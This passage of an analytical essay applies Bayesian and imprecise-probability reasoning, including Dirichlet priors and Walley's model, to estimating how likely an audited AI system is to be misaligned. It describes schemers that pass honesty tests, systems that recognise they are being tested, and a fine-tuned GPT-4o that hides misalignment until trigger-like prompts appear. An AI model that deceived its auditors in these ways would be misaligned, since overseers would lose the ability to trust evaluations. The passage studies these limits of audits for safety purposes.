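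| Perks: 1 in total, shared equally among cells | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Haldane: 0 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Top-down: 1 for aligned, 1 shared among the misaligned kinds | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.02, 0.02 |

Perks's prior keeps the total weight fixed, which removes most but not all of the difference, because the misaligned cells still get nine tenths of the weight on the longer list. Haldane's prior removes the difference by setting the total weight to zero, but it describes uncertainty badly, because ten audits that found no misalignment would make it certain that the next system is aligned.

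The top-down prior works because Dirichlet distributions have a property called pooling. Merging cells adds their prior weights and their audit counts. If the nine misaligned kinds share a total weight of 1, their combined probability after ten audits is (1 + 1)/12, and it would be the same for any number of kinds. Weights of 1 for misaligned and 1 for aligned give "misaligned" a prior probability of 0.5, which the analyst has to defend. With weights of 0.4 for misaligned and 1.6 for aligned, the prior is 0.2 and the probability after ten audits is 0.12.

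A longer list of misaligned kinds does not change the total, but it makes a repeat of the same kind less likely. Suppose the one misaligned system pursued a stray proxy. If the nine misaligned kinds share a weight of 1 equally, the next misaligned system is of the same kind with probability (1 + 1/9)/(1 + 1), or 0.56. If the list has only two misaligned kinds, the probability is 0.75.

### Walley's range of probabilities

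Walley (1996) proposed a method that requires no prior split. His main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours, from which someone draws six marbles, one of them red. If each listed colour gets a weight of 1, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8 when the list is "red" and "not red", but 2/16 when it names ten colours. Walley argues that the answer shouldn't depend on the list, especially when people don't know which colours are possible.

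His imprecise Dirichlet model fixes only the total prior weight, s, and considers every way of dividing it among the cells. The lowest probability comes from giving the event none of the weight, and the highest from giving it all of it:

lower probability = a / (n + s), upper probability = (a + s) / (n + s),

where a is the number of times the event has happened in n observations. The number of cells doesn't appear in either formula. With s = 2, the probability of a red marble lies between 1/8 and 3/8. For the audits that found 1 misaligned system in 10, the probability that the next one is misaligned lies between 1/12 and 3/12, or 0.08 and 0.25. This holds whether the list has one misaligned cell or nine. For 1 in 100, the range is 0.01 to 0.03.

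Before any audits, the range is 0 to 1. After n audits its width is s/(n + s), so with s = 2, two audits halve it. The range includes the Bayes–Laplace answer for the two-cell list, 0.17, but not the 0.50 that the same prior gives for ten cells.

The drawback is that a range doesn't always settle a decision. Suppose a developer will release the next system only if the probability of misalignment is below 0.2. The range of 0.08 to 0.25 falls on both sides of that threshold. Four more audits that found nothing would lower the upper limit to 3/16, or about 0.19, which would put the whole range below the threshold.

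The choice of s could also settle whether the developer can release the system. With s = 1, the range after ten audits is 0.09 to 0.18, and the developer can release it immediately. Walley suggested 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). Bernard explains that s must be large enough for the range to cover the answers from reasonable priors, but small enough that people can still learn from data. A value of 1 covers Perks's prior. Bernard found some reasons to prefer 2 when there are many categories, but considers the question open. Other methods produce ranges without such a parameter. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin base theirs on the observations alone and assume nothing about how many categories exist.

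An analyst also can't find the upper probability of "misaligned" by adding the upper probabilities of its kinds, and has to calculate it directly. If the one misaligned system pursued a stray proxy, that kind has an upper probability of 0.25, and each of the other eight kinds has an upper probability of 2/12. These sum to 1.58, but the upper probability of "misaligned" is only 0.25, because the full prior weight of 2 can go to any one kind but not to all of them at once.

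A more serious objection is to the assumption that audits are never wrong. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that if an observation can be mistaken in either direction, however rarely, the range in Walley's model stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. Its example is a medical test that sometimes misses an illness and sometimes reports one that isn't there.

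This happens for the same reason that the range for the red object stayed at 0 to 1 after a hundred witness reports. However many fallible audits come back clean, the set includes priors extreme enough to outweigh them. A single clean result from a perfect audit shows that not every system is misaligned, which is enough to defeat even the most extreme priors.

Real audits of AI systems are far from perfect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, so an auditor who ran only that evaluation would have passed it. But when its instructions resembled the original coding data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

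An analyst who tries to fix this by excluding the most extreme priors again has to choose limits for "misaligned" and for every kind within it. Piatti and colleagues suggest that statisticians may have to give up on finding a prior that both treats all cells alike and does not depend on how finely they are divided. Similarly, Halpern and Koller found that methods that do not depend on the list at all support very few conclusions.

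Walley's model also assumes that the next system resembles those already audited. Ten audits of current models might support a range of 0.08 to 0.25 for the eleventh, but they are much weaker evidence about a far more capable system that understands it is under test.

### How much evidence it takes to undo an inflated prior

A person who has adopted equal shares can still hope that evidence will correct them. If a list has 99 misaligned goals and one aligned goal, equal shares give odds of 99 to 1 in favour of misalignment. One bit of evidence for alignment halves these odds, so bringing them to 1 to 1 takes log2(99), or about 6.6 bits. Lowering the probability of misalignment to 0.2 takes about 8.6 bits. Every tenfold increase in the number of misaligned goals adds about 3.3 bits to each figure.

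In the earlier example of an honest test, an aligned system always passed and a misaligned one passed three times in eight. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds of misalignment by 3/8, which is 1.4 bits of evidence. Starting from odds of 99 to 1, five passes would lower the probability of misalignment to 0.42, and seven would lower it to 0.09. This is a modest amount of evidence, but the calculation holds only if the tests are independent. A system that passes once because it recognised the test will probably pass the next one for the same reason.

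Evidence also has to distinguish between possibilities to change their relative probabilities. Suppose a list gives equal probability to nine misaligned kinds of system and one aligned kind. The system then cheats on a task, which each misaligned kind would do with probability 0.8 and the aligned kind with probability 0.2. The odds of misalignment rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, but each of the nine kinds still has a ninth of the misaligned total, because the evidence multiplied all their probabilities by the same factor. The odds of a schemer compared with a reward seeker, for example, are still those the list implied.

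Behaviour in training often can't show which motivations a model has. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the motivations training favours most all lead to the same behaviour during training, though they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Similarly, under the random sampling in Mingard and colleagues' calculations, functions that perfectly fit the training data keep their relative probabilities from before training.

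The problem is worst when some kinds of misaligned system behave exactly like aligned ones. Suppose that 50 of the 99 misaligned goals belong to schemers that always pass the honesty test, and the other 49 belong to systems that often fail it. As the passes accumulate, the 49 become negligible, but the odds of misalignment never fall below 50 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the list had put all the schemers in one cell, the odds would have settled at 1 to 1. More of these tests would not bring the two answers together.

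If schemers failed a test one time in ten and aligned systems never failed it, each pass would provide 0.15 bits of evidence against scheming. It would take 38 independent passes to bring odds of 50 to 1 in favor of scheming down to even.
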